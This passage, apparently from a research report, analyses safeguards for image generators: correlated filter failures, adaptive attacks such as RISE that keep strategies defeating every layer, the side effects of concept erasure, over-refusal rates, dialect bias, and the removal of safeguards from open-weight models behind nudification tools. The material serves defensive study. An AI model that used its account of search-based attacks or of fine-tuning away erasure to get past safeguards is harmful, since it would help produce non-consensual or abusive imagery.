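The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough test. If their four filters had made unrelated mistakes within each category, about 2.3% of prompts would have produced a risky picture despite all four. The real figure was 8.9%, nearly four times as high. (The published figures contain at least one mistake, since in the category for weapons the four filters together let through more than the text classifier did alone. Leaving out that category hardly changes the comparison.)

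The filters overlapped almost completely on risky prompts for pictures of political figures. The keyword list alone let through 17.8% of these prompts, and adding the other three filters reduced this only to 17.7%. The text classifier alone blocked about two-thirds of these prompts, but the keyword list would have blocked nearly all of those anyway.

The mistakes of OpenAI's two checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0 overlapped much less, and together the checks missed only a few more pictures than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. But the test used fixed prompts, so nobody could search for requests that get past both checks.

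The pictures that White Circle collected had already passed the service's own safeguards, so the share of violations that a further detector finds among them is the conditional rate in the formula. The table gives this share for nudity.

| Detector | Leonardo.ai | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 55% | 8% | 5% | 24% |
| Stable Diffusion's original filter | 73% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
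| CLIP-based detector from LAION | 95% | 11% | 77% | 57% |
| Gemini with strict criteria | 76% | 70% | 91% | 71% |

Stable Diffusion's filter found nearly three-quarters of the violations from Leonardo.ai but only about a tenth of those from DALL·E 3, probably because DALL·E 3 had already stopped most of the pictures that a simple detector can recognise. Adding NudeNet to DALL·E 3 would have blocked only about one in twelve of the violations that got through. Multiplying DALL·E 3's failure rate by NudeNet's miss rate on ordinary nude pictures would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of adding NudeNet.

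These samples are small, with only 21 confirmed violations from GPT-Image-2 and 22 from Nano Banana 2. The researchers also chose many of the pictures for their high Gemini scores, which favours Gemini in the comparison. But the drop in the two weakest detectors' performance between Leonardo.ai and the other services is too large to be due to sampling chance.

### Why the same requests get through

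Filters often share parts. Stable Diffusion's original filter, the LAION detector and the version of Q16 that White Circle tested all use CLIP to turn pictures into vectors. If CLIP gives two different pictures nearly the same vector, none of these detectors can easily distinguish them. Filters that share an encoder can still catch different things. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the LAION detector was good at sexual content and bad at blood, while Q16 was good at blood and bad at sexual content, because their makers had trained them for different purposes. Combining the two therefore helps, but neither helps with logos.

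Filters trained on the same labelled examples may also all miss a kind of violation that few of those examples show. Borderline content adds to the problem, since people disagree about how to label it. A firm may also use one model for several checks. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI has a multimodal model inspect both the generator's input and the finished picture. If that model has learned the policy wrongly, both checks could be affected.

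Separate companies can have the same weaknesses when they use the same classifiers. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that platforms have depended on only a few classifiers to find new child sexual abuse images. An image that one classifier misses may get past every platform that uses that classifier.

Erasure and filtering could also fail on the same prompts. A prompt filter that uses the generator's own text encoder relies on the same vectors as an erasure method that edits cross-attention, so an unusual wording that the encoder doesn't place near the forbidden concept might get past both. An image filter is more likely to catch the result, because it doesn't depend on the wording. But an erased model may also draw the concept in a weakened form, as when ESD removed the crosses from churches and left the buildings. An image filter that relied on the missing details would be more likely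 to miss such a picture, although the picture might also do less harm.

Finally, attackers target the whole system. When a prompt passes the text filter but the resulting picture is blocked, a program like RISE tries something else. It keeps the strategies that defeat every layer, which selects for cases where the filters fail together, however rare those cases are among ordinary requests.

### Many attempts

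An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, by the formula behind Creţu and colleagues' query count. The table compares the three totals from the layered example.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
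| 0.1% (unrelated failures) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1.5% (some overlap) | 14% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% (complete overlap) | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

So layers whose failures overlap completely give an attacker better odds after 10 attempts than unrelated ones do after 100.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. If the prompt filter always treats the same prompt the same way, resending a blocked prompt is useless, so an attacker who doesn't vary the request will do worse than the table suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. On DALL·E 3, RISE's confirmed success rate for nudity rose from 5.2% of prompts during the search to 13.3% with the best strategies. On GPT-Image-2, it rose from 1.5% to 3.3%. At 3.3%, with independent attempts, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after 21 prompts and a 95% chance after 91 prompts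 (273 pictures).

A thousand users who each try once together have the same 63% chance of at least one success as one user who tries a thousand times. Limits on each account can't prevent this, so the operator has to reduce the failure rate or accept that some violating pictures will appear.

### What an operator can add

Limits on attempts help a lot against a single persistent attacker if the failure rate is low. Suppose the layers let through 0.1% of harmful requests and the operator suspends any account after 20 of them. One account then has a 2% chance of at least one success, and an attacker needs 35 accounts for even odds. At a failure rate of 5%, one account has a 64% chance under the same limit.

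The limit works only if the operator notices the attempts. When RISE succeeded on 3.3% of prompts, about 29 failed for each success, which should make an attacker conspicuous. But many failed prompts produce a harmless picture without triggering a block, as most of OpenAI's test prompts for Images 2.5 did. An operator that counts only blocked requests may therefore miss many of the attempts, but counting every odd request risks suspending innocent users.

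Attackers can also do some of their practice on other systems. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that strategies discovered on one service could help a search on another. But when they trained a prompt-writing model on results from their own test system, its success rate rose from 3.9% to 6.8% there and fell from 6.2% to 5.4% on DALL·E 3. Attackers therefore still benefit from making many attempts on the real service, and limits and bans make that harder.

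Operators can learn from attacks as well. Of 2,048 prompts that an earlier project had published, about 0.8% got past DALL·E 3 according to Gemini, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. This fits White Circle's observation that operators often patch prompts that used to work, but doesn't prove it, because the project had developed its prompts against a much older open model. A strategy is harder to patch than a prompt because it can generate many new prompts, which may be why RISE succeeded where lists of known prompts failed.

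Adding a different kind of detector helps more than adding a similar one. Gemini found 70% of the violations that had passed DALL·E 3's safeguards, while NudeNet found 8%. An operator could therefore have stopped most of them by having a multimodal model check for that specific violation. However, a third of Gemini's flags in that sample were wrong. On a larger set of 582 labelled pictures, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased the share of flags that were correct from 70% to 95%, but cut the share of violations found from 84% to 39%.

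White Circle's attack also searched for pictures that Gemini would flag. If Gemini were part of the service, an attacker would instead search for pictures that it misses, and the 70% would probably fall. Another problem with using some multimodal models as filters is that they refuse to judge some pictures, as GPT-4.1 did with 242 of the 582. An operator could block every picture that the model refuses to judge, as long as those don't include many harmless ones.

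Evidence from outside the picture, such as an account's age, its earlier blocks or a sudden burst of similar requests, is harder to manipulate by rewording a prompt because it doesn't depend on how an encoder represents nudity. An operator can also try to change what the user does next. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announces measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help, alongside the company's new image classifier. These measures might stop someone who would otherwise have kept trying, but are unlikely to affect a determined attacker.

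### An erased model behind filters

Hardly any published experiments test an erased model together with filters, although combining them is an obvious design for a hosted service. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They tested six methods that change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including UCE, RECE and MACE, on the same prompts as their filters, but they ran the two kinds of safeguard separately.

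Their results still limit what a combination could achieve. For copyrighted cartoon characters, 82.6% of prompts worked on the unprotected model, 15.7% worked with the best erasure method, and 3.0% worked with the keyword list. If the failures were unrelated, using both safeguards would leave about 0.6%. If every prompt that got past the keyword list also defeated the erasure, using both would leave 3.0%, and the erasure would add nothing. A record of which prompts defeated each safeguard would be enough to determine where the real result lies between these two figures.

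The "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 offers an indirect comparison because it makes the generator less likely to draw forbidden content. In OpenAI's tests, violations that got past the filters made up 0.84% of all pictures in this mode, almost the same as the 0.87% in the standard mode. The share would have been only about 0.26% if the filters had caught the same proportion of violations in both modes, so the safer generator had mostly eliminated pictures that the filters would have blocked anyway.

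An erased model, which can't draw a concept well, might help more than thinking mode, which only reinterprets the request. To test this, researchers could run an erased model and its original behind the same filters, first with a fixed set of prompts and then with an attacker that adapts to each complete system. The fixed prompts would measure how much erasure helps with ordinary requests, and the adaptive attack would show whether it makes the remaining failures harder to find. The second result matters more to an operator whose filters already stop most plain requests.

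## What each approach costs ordinary users

A developer can make almost any safeguard stop more harmful images by making it less selective. A generator that couldn't draw people would never produce nudity, and a filter that blocked every request would miss nothing. Failure rates therefore need to be read alongside the harm to legitimate use. When a safeguard interferes with a legitimate request, concept removal gives the user a wrong or worse picture, while a filter usually gives them no picture.

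### Concepts close to the erased one

*EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompted the model for related concepts. These were objects that look similar (tigers after erasing "cat"), artists with similar styles (Cézanne after Van Gogh), members of the same category (koi after "goldfish") and things people mention together (the moon after "sun"). Each concept had at least ten prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. The benchmark used CLIP to check whether each picture matched its prompt.

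| Method | Erased object | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Same category | Paired things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 36.7% | 57.5% |

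UCE barely harmed related concepts, but the erased object still appeared in about half as many pictures as before. AdvUnlearn and Receler, which train against attacks, erased the most and did the most damage, much as gradient ascent and STEREO did in tests by Lu and colleagues. Broader edits are better at blocking synonyms such as "kitten", though they tend to affect related concepts such as tigers too. Synonyms still produced the erased object 68.3% of the time after UCE but only 20.0% after Receler.

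After Receler erased one artist's style, the model lost about two-thirds of its success at reproducing the styles of similar artists. An artist who objects to imitation has a claim over their own style, but that claim doesn't extend to other artists' styles.

A picture can also score well on CLIP and still be poor. Eleven participants compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that the edit was meant to preserve, with one picture from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. They judged the original model's picture better in 74.2% of comparisons, even though UCE had the best scores in the table. The preference was strong, but the group was small and came from the researchers' own institution.

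In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found more damage to concepts the model was meant to keep. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". The model drew the concepts it was meant to keep about 92% of the time before erasure and 53% to 67% of the time afterwards, depending on the method. The drop was largest for concepts closest to the erased one. In one example, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

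UCE again did the least damage, but its 67% is hard to reconcile with the small losses in *EraseBench*. The choice of targets may explain the difference. *EraseBench* erased whole concepts such as "cat", while some targets here were combinations like "blue couch", which share words with many harmless prompts.

Erasure also moved attributes to the wrong object. Given a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with couches erased may draw a blue plant. The attribute ended up on the second object in about 35% of pictures from the unedited model and 52% to 61% after erasure.

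### Feet, bellies and armpits

When the target is nudity, the closest neighbours are ordinary parts of the body. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 ways of suppressing nudity, violence and horror, including steering methods. They call the loss of ordinary body parts "excessive erasure" and measure it by subtraction:

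score = reduction in intimate parts − reduction in other parts

A method that removed 80% of intimate parts (breasts, genitals and buttocks) and 68% of other parts (such as feet, armpits and bellies) would score 12 points, about what the best method, the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, achieved. ESD-x and AdvUnlearn scored about 10, UCE 3.4, ESD-u −0.3 and SalUn −6.4. SalUn's score means it removed ordinary parts more thoroughly than intimate ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training on unsafe pictures, from which it seems to have learned to associate the whole body with nudity.

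The score's weakness is that it gives zero both to a method that removes nothing and to one that removes every body part. Image-quality scores can mislead in a similar way. ESD-u made the best-looking pictures from 10,000 ordinary captions, but with the broad list of targets used in that comparison, it had removed only 5% of the unsafe content. Safe Latent Diffusion shows the trade-off more clearly because its strength is adjustable. Its maximum setting removed 92% of unsafe pictures, compared with 58% at the medium setting, but worsened a standard measure of image quality from 24.0 to 33.4 (lower is better).

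### An example: erasing "nudity"

Suppose users ask an image generator for an anatomy plate for a nursing textbook, a charcoal life drawing, a mother breastfeeding, and a naked picture of a real person who has not agreed to it. A general-purpose service should draw the first three and refuse the fourth. All four show bare skin, but they differ in purpose and consent.

An edit to the weights can't take the context of a request into account. UCE mainly changes the response to particular words, so the figure in a life drawing would probably come out clothed, while a picture of breastfeeding might survive because its prompt need not mention nudity. ESD-u also suppresses nudity that the prompt doesn't name, which makes it the better safeguard but puts the breastfeeding picture at risk. The benchmarks by Amara and Saha and their colleagues mostly test things like tigers and chairs, so they don't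 measure how much legitimate nudity would be lost.

A filter can make exceptions, but only if someone writes them. *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image filter, defines one blocked category as all images that show a woman's naked breast. Another, for "grotesque" pictures, includes ugly scars and body lesions. Taken literally, these rules would block pictures of breastfeeding, mastectomy scars and many of the skin conditions taught in a dermatology course. An operator could fix that by adding a sentence to the policy, but users could then get around the filter by falsely typing "for a medical textbook". A service could reserve the broadest exceptions for customers whose work it has checked.

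### Harmless requests that filters refuse

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often image systems refuse harmless prompts that look risky, such as a request for a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. They also tested a harmful counterpart of each prompt, and counted the response as safe if the system refused or drew something harmless.

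| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, sexual category | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the programming interface | 18.5% | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an added image filter | 2.0% | 7.5% | 19.5% |

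Cheng and colleagues wanted prompts near the boundary, so they kept those that another model often refused, and these rates therefore don't show how often the systems refuse harmless prompts in everyday use. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier, but comparing them is still useful. Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts. However, DALL·E 3's programming interface handled more harmful prompts safely and refused fewer harmless ones than FLUX and Imagen, so a better filter can reduce both kinds of mistake. DALL·E 3 was much stricter in ChatGPT than through the programming interface. Per 100 prompts of each kind, the ChatGPT version handled 15 more harmful ones safely and refused 33 more harmless ones.

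Some refusals seemed to depend on alarming words rather than on the picture requested. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. When a language model reworded the harmless prompts in the sexual category, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 36.5% to 7.0%, but only about two-thirds of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

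OpenAI (2025) reports a similar trade-off for its own 4o image generator, which it tested on conversations that outside testers had designed to break the safeguards. With only the prompt and image filters, 4.5% of the results were unsafe, and the system refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well cut unsafe results to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%.

### Filters and dialect

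Some users face more false alarms than others. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. They then ran three text filters on every version: the open classifier NSFW-T, Latent Guard, and OpenAI's moderation classifier.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless blocked | Latent Guard: harmless blocked | OpenAI: harmful caught |
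|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, which blocks any prompt scoring above 0.5, gave a harmless prompt about an unmade bed with a laptop on it a score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, so it would block only the second version. OpenAI's classifier blocked only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any variety of English, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in all five dialects than in standard English, although the difference for Indian English was negligible.

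To check whether the filters were simply reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard prompts until CLIP's text vectors had shifted as far as they did for each dialect. The errors hardly changed NSFW-T's false alarms, so that filter is reacting to the dialects themselves. The same errors raised Latent Guard's false alarms by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, which accounts for most or all of the increases it showed on dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues also count Latent Guard's higher catch rate on harmful dialect prompts as part of the "dialect penalty". The higher rate shows that the filter reacts to dialect, but catching more harmful prompts hardly harms users.

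PromptGuard, which adds safety vectors to every prompt, also interfered more with harmless requests written in dialect. By a rough automatic measure, it caused 20% of harmless pictures to stray from the request when the prompt was in standard English, and 40% to 50% when it was in dialect. For Safe Latent Diffusion, the figure was below 1% for both standard English and dialect. The audit did not cover models with edited weights.

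A small share of dialect examples in a classifier's training data may be enough to even out its false-alarm rates. When a classifier was trained only on standard English, its false-alarm rates for dialects differed from its standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the average gap was about 0.1 points. But the training and test prompts came from the same machine translation, and no native speakers checked them, so real users might see less improvement.

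### One edit or a check on every request

Erasing a concept uses the developer's computing time only once. Chen and colleagues measured about 1 minute per concept for MACE, 2 for UCE and 7 for ESD on a single graphics processor. AdvUnlearn took 10 hours. A filter has to run for every request. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on a moderation system for child safety, reports that the image filter LlavaGuard takes more than 4 seconds per picture. At that speed, checking 33 pictures takes as long as UCE's edit, and checking about 9,000 takes as long as AdvUnlearn's. Checking the 4 billion images a week that people make with OpenAI's products would require roughly 26,000 processors running continuously.

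This sum overstates the processor time filtering needs, because operators can run a small classifier on every picture and send only the doubtful ones to a large model. The timings also come from different tests, and they leave out some of the work of editing a model. After each edit, the developer has to check whether related concepts were affected, and that work grows with the number of concepts erased.

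Erasure's biggest drawback is that it makes policy harder to change. To allow a concept again, the developer has to restore the weights saved before the edit and redo any later edits that should stay, whereas with a filter the developer only has to change a rule.

A developer who wants to erase a long list of concepts can keep the computation manageable by choosing a fast method. On one processor, 300 separate erasures would take about four months with AdvUnlearn but only about 11 hours with UCE. Keeping the erasure effective is harder. ESD-u removed 64% of nudity from pictures made with the I2P prompts when its target was four words for nudity, but only 6% of the unsafe pictures when its target was 14 words covering nudity, violence and horror. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because violence and horror are harder to erase, but the drop is large.

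A developer also can't always shorten the list by erasing a broad category. After UCE erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced one 94% of the time, down from 96%. Saha and colleagues got better results by erasing the variants of an object one at a time than all at once, but this requires more edits and leaves more neighbouring concepts to check.

An operator can add entries to a filter's list without changing the generator, but false alarms accumulate as the list grows. If each of 300 entries wrongly blocked a different 0.01% of harmless requests, the whole list would block 3% of them. However, the operator can see which entry caused a block and remove it.

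### Sparing the neighbours

Newer erasure methods try to protect related concepts directly. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, first search a large collection of terms for the target's neighbours. They then multiply the cross-attention tables by

P = I − βP_F + γP_N P_F

Here I leaves a vector unchanged, P_F keeps only the part along the erased concept, and P_N keeps only the part along the neighbours. β sets how much the method removes, and γ sets how much it puts back. Suppose the erased dog breed is the vector (1, 0) and a related breed is (0.6, 0.8). Removing everything along the first direction turns the related breed into (0, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original. With β = γ = 1, the last term changes the result to about (0.22, 1.09) and raises the similarity to 0.90.

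In tests with two flowers and two dog breeds as targets, the new method kept 76% to 84% of the model's accuracy on other flowers or breeds. UCE kept 49% to 62%, and RECE kept 61% to 73%. But RECE removed all four targets completely, while a classifier still recognised two of them in 12% and 16% of the new method's pictures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from erasing the targets less thoroughly.

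The method also loses part of erasure's advantage in computation, because its later stages check for traces of the concept at every denoising step, which takes an extra pass through the network. To erase several concepts, it stores a separate edit for each and applies only those that match the prompt. That should limit interference between edits, but it relies on recognising the concept in the prompt, as a prompt filter does.

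Supporters of filters can point out that customers can set their own thresholds and appeal blocks. The developer in *API Issue* complained of a wrongful block, but received an error message with the reason (the check on the finished picture had flagged sexual content), a request number and a contact for disputes. If a user asks for a tiger and a model with erased concepts produces an empty hillside, the user gets no such message and may not know that a safeguard was responsible. The value of an appeal depends on how often appeals succeed, which OpenAI doesn't report in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5.

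## What protection remains once the weights are public?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide which of its safeguards to keep. But many people use such a model through a website or phone app run by someone else, who can filter prompts and images just as the operator of a hosted service can. The remaining protection therefore depends on who runs the model, as well as on what the user wants and knows how to do.

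### Four kinds of user

A casual user types a request into any available tool and gives up if the tool blocks it. A well-meaning fine-tuner trains the model further on harmless pictures. A determined user without technical skill can't alter a model but will keep looking for a tool that makes the forbidden picture. A skilled user can edit the code and retrain the weights.

| Safeguard | Casual user | Well-meaning fine-tuner | Determined user without technical skill | Skilled user |
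|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Makes the concept rarer, though the model may still compose it | May lose some of its effect | Works until they find a model that has learned the concept | Can add the concept by fine-tuning |
| Concept erasure | Stops many plain requests | May come undone by accident | Works until they find an unerased or altered copy | Can reverse it by fine-tuning |
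| Filter or steering step released with the model | Works if the tool's maker kept it | Works if they keep it | Works until they find a tool without it | Can remove it from the code |
| Filter run by a website or app | Works | Works on that website or app | Works until they try another one | Doesn't affect their own copy |

For a casual user, a filter works only if the person who built the tool kept it. Casper and colleagues say releasing a filter alongside an open model can be very valuable, even though anyone who has the model can trivially disable it. Erasure has an advantage when developers are careless, because someone who builds a small website around an open model can drop the filter just by not adding it, but would have to do extra work to bring back an erased concept.

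People who fine-tune a model with good intentions are a risk mainly to erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that training on harmless pictures can bring an erased concept back. These people may then publish the new version without noticing that its safeguard is gone.

Users don't have to defeat any safeguards, because other people have already built tools without them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes nearly 200 programs for "nudifying" photographs, along with open face-swapping models. These tools let people with no technical skill make non-consensual intimate images of adults within minutes.

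Nothing in the table stops a skilled user for long. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning an open-weight model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Creţu and colleagues found that data filtering did no better in their tests. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make removing them burdensome.

### Altered models that other people share

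A user who can't retrain a model can download one that somebody else has retrained. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed public listings on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share models, and identified almost 35,000 model variants made to depict particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

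Those totals work out at about 430 downloads per variant, though some variants are surely far more popular than others and one person may download many. Sharing changes what a safeguard has to achieve. If A is the work of altering a model, n the number of people who download the result, and F the work of finding and running it, then the average work per person is

A/n + F

If an alteration takes 40 hours and 430 people download the result, the work averages less than six minutes per person. A better erasure method that made the alteration ten times slower would raise the average to about 56 minutes, but only the person altering the model would have to do that work. Tamper resistance therefore helps against this route only if it discourages nearly everyone who has the skill to alter the model. Removing altered models from popular sites instead increases F, the effort that every user has to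 make.

Bengio and colleagues say that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which sharing also helps to explain. Casper and colleagues say the same, citing sources that include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Neither gives a percentage to show how far ahead of other tools the modified models are. Still, their claim suggests that many offenders use models that have been altered since release, which limits what a developer can achieve with safeguards that somebody else can remove.

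Know-how spreads in much the same way. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes ongoing research by Kevin Butler's team into how people use internet forums to share the resources and knowledge behind these images. Butler also points to a strong link between such images and domestic violence, so some of the people making them may know their victims well.

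When one site removes altered models, users can upload them to another. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban may still have made the models harder to find, but a public search tool for the copies reduced that effect.

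Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Transformer sent the company links in July 2025 to models that broke this rule. Hugging Face removed only some of them and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. Its head of communications said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a user sharing more than a dozen LoRAs meant for making fake nudes of prominent figures in and around politics. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

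### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

People can also use open models on Hugging Face without downloading anything. The site hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", free demonstrations that let visitors run a model from their web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated these Spaces for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They tested what the models behind some Spaces could do, checked the code of others for filters, and recorded what visitors asked for.

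The first test covered the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest on 25 June 2026. Each model received an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to undress the person. Seven complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

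The researchers selected the nine models by Hugging Face's default ranking, which sorts by "relevance", though news reports often describe them as the most used or most popular tools on the site. The project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), also refers to the most widely used Spaces. The result shows that a visitor looking for an image editor would soon find one that undresses people. Nine models are too few to estimate reliably what proportion of all editing tools do this.

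The 3% figure comes from a different sample. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Margaret Hassan to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2026). Only 3% of them, or about 15, had code to check the finished picture or video, and none had code to check prompts or uploaded images. Most of the Spaces that checked their outputs used the filter released with Stable Diffusion, which has the weaknesses that Rando and colleagues found.

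The language model may have misread some of the code or missed a filter in an external service that a Space relies on. But the true figure would be reassuring only if the model had missed a great many filters.

These findings strengthen the case for changing the weights. If nudity had been erased from the models behind these Spaces, the erasure would have applied even though almost no Space had a filter. How well it would have worked is uncertain, because most tests of erasure use only text prompts, while an image editor also receives a photograph. Lu and colleagues found that some erased models could complete a partial image of the erased concept. An uploaded photograph might have a similar effect.

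### What visitors asked for

To learn how people use these tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Nothing in the Spaces' names or descriptions suggested sexual content. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The researchers classified them with a vision-language model and checked a sample by hand.

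About 73% of the submissions were sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. The target was a minor in 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50 submissions in one week. Only 3.6% of requests involved somebody recognisable, such as a celebrity. Nearly all the others showed ordinary people, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of them were AI-generated.

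Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more of it. That is reasonable for those Spaces but less so for image-editing Spaces in general. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. Every visitor received an error, and someone determined to get a sexual picture may have reworded the request several times while someone who wanted a background removed went elsewhere. People with harmless requests can also use ChatGPT or Gemini, but people those services refuse have a reason to try Hugging Face.

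Even if the true share of sexual requests were half as large, this would be a serious misuse of a free tool. The people making these requests needed no technical skill, so they are the users a website filter can most easily stop.

### Can a host check what its users build?

According to Hassan's letter, which cites reporting by *Wired*, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how far some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across its whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked the company to tell her by 20 August whether it had tried either, and what specific limitations had stopped it.

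Notimérica's *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reports that AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter prompts, uploaded photographs and finished pictures centrally, instead of leaving the decision to each developer. Central filtering is difficult because a Space consists of its developer's own code. One Space may take a prompt and a photograph, while another may take a sketch and a set of sliders, so the host can't know in advance which part of the code handles the user's request.

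Bouchaud and Faddoul's *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (August 2026) answered the objection about arbitrary code (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery). They found that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework that lets other programs operate a Space automatically. A host could therefore test most Spaces by sending them trial requests. The researchers built a system to do this, and it found several Spaces that would undress a person in a photograph.

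Their prototype shows that a host can find dangerous tools, but not that it can filter every request. Finding them is easier because testing a Space takes only a few trial requests, which the host can repeat whenever the code changes. A filter has to work on all the traffic without breaking tools that handle pictures in unusual ways. Even if Hugging Face is right that it can't filter everything, it could remove the tools that fail a test, or require their developers to add a filter before it restores them.

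Bouchaud and Faddoul also propose a two-part check of the pictures as a better test than looking for nudity, because adults may make sexual pictures legitimately.

1. A face-recognition program measures how similar the face in the finished picture is to the face in the uploaded one.
2. A classifier decides whether the finished picture is sexual.

The system reports a problem only if the faces match and the picture is sexual. It would therefore allow a nude image of an imaginary person, which a simple nudity filter would block. But it can't detect consent, so it would also flag people who make sexual edits of their own photos. The researchers accept that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary and that nudity detectors miss some abuse, including requests that put a clothed woman in a sexualised pose. The check also fails when a model can generate a celebrity's face without a photograph.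 The researchers suggest adding a program that recognises celebrities for those cases.

App stores must likewise choose whether to judge a tool by its description or by what it can do. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that advertise nudification, but an app can offer the same ability without advertising it. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports a systematic audit of face-swapping apps that found most of them unsafe. If the stores act only on advertising, a developer can keep an app listed by rewriting its description.

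An app that runs the model on its own servers is in the same position as a hosted service. If the model runs on the user's phone, a skilled person may be able to remove the filter, though most users would not know how. In either case the protection depends on the app's maker, and a maker who profits from nudification has no reason to provide it. Only the app store, the hosting provider or the authorities can then intervene.

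### Testing for an illegal ability without using it

A host can use an AI-generated photograph to test whether a tool undresses adults, as AI Forensics did, but it can't run a similar test for child sexual abuse material. Producing such images is illegal in the United States and many other countries, whatever the purpose, including testing. A harmless stand-in like the one Creţu and colleagues used can't show whether a particular model on a website can produce this material.

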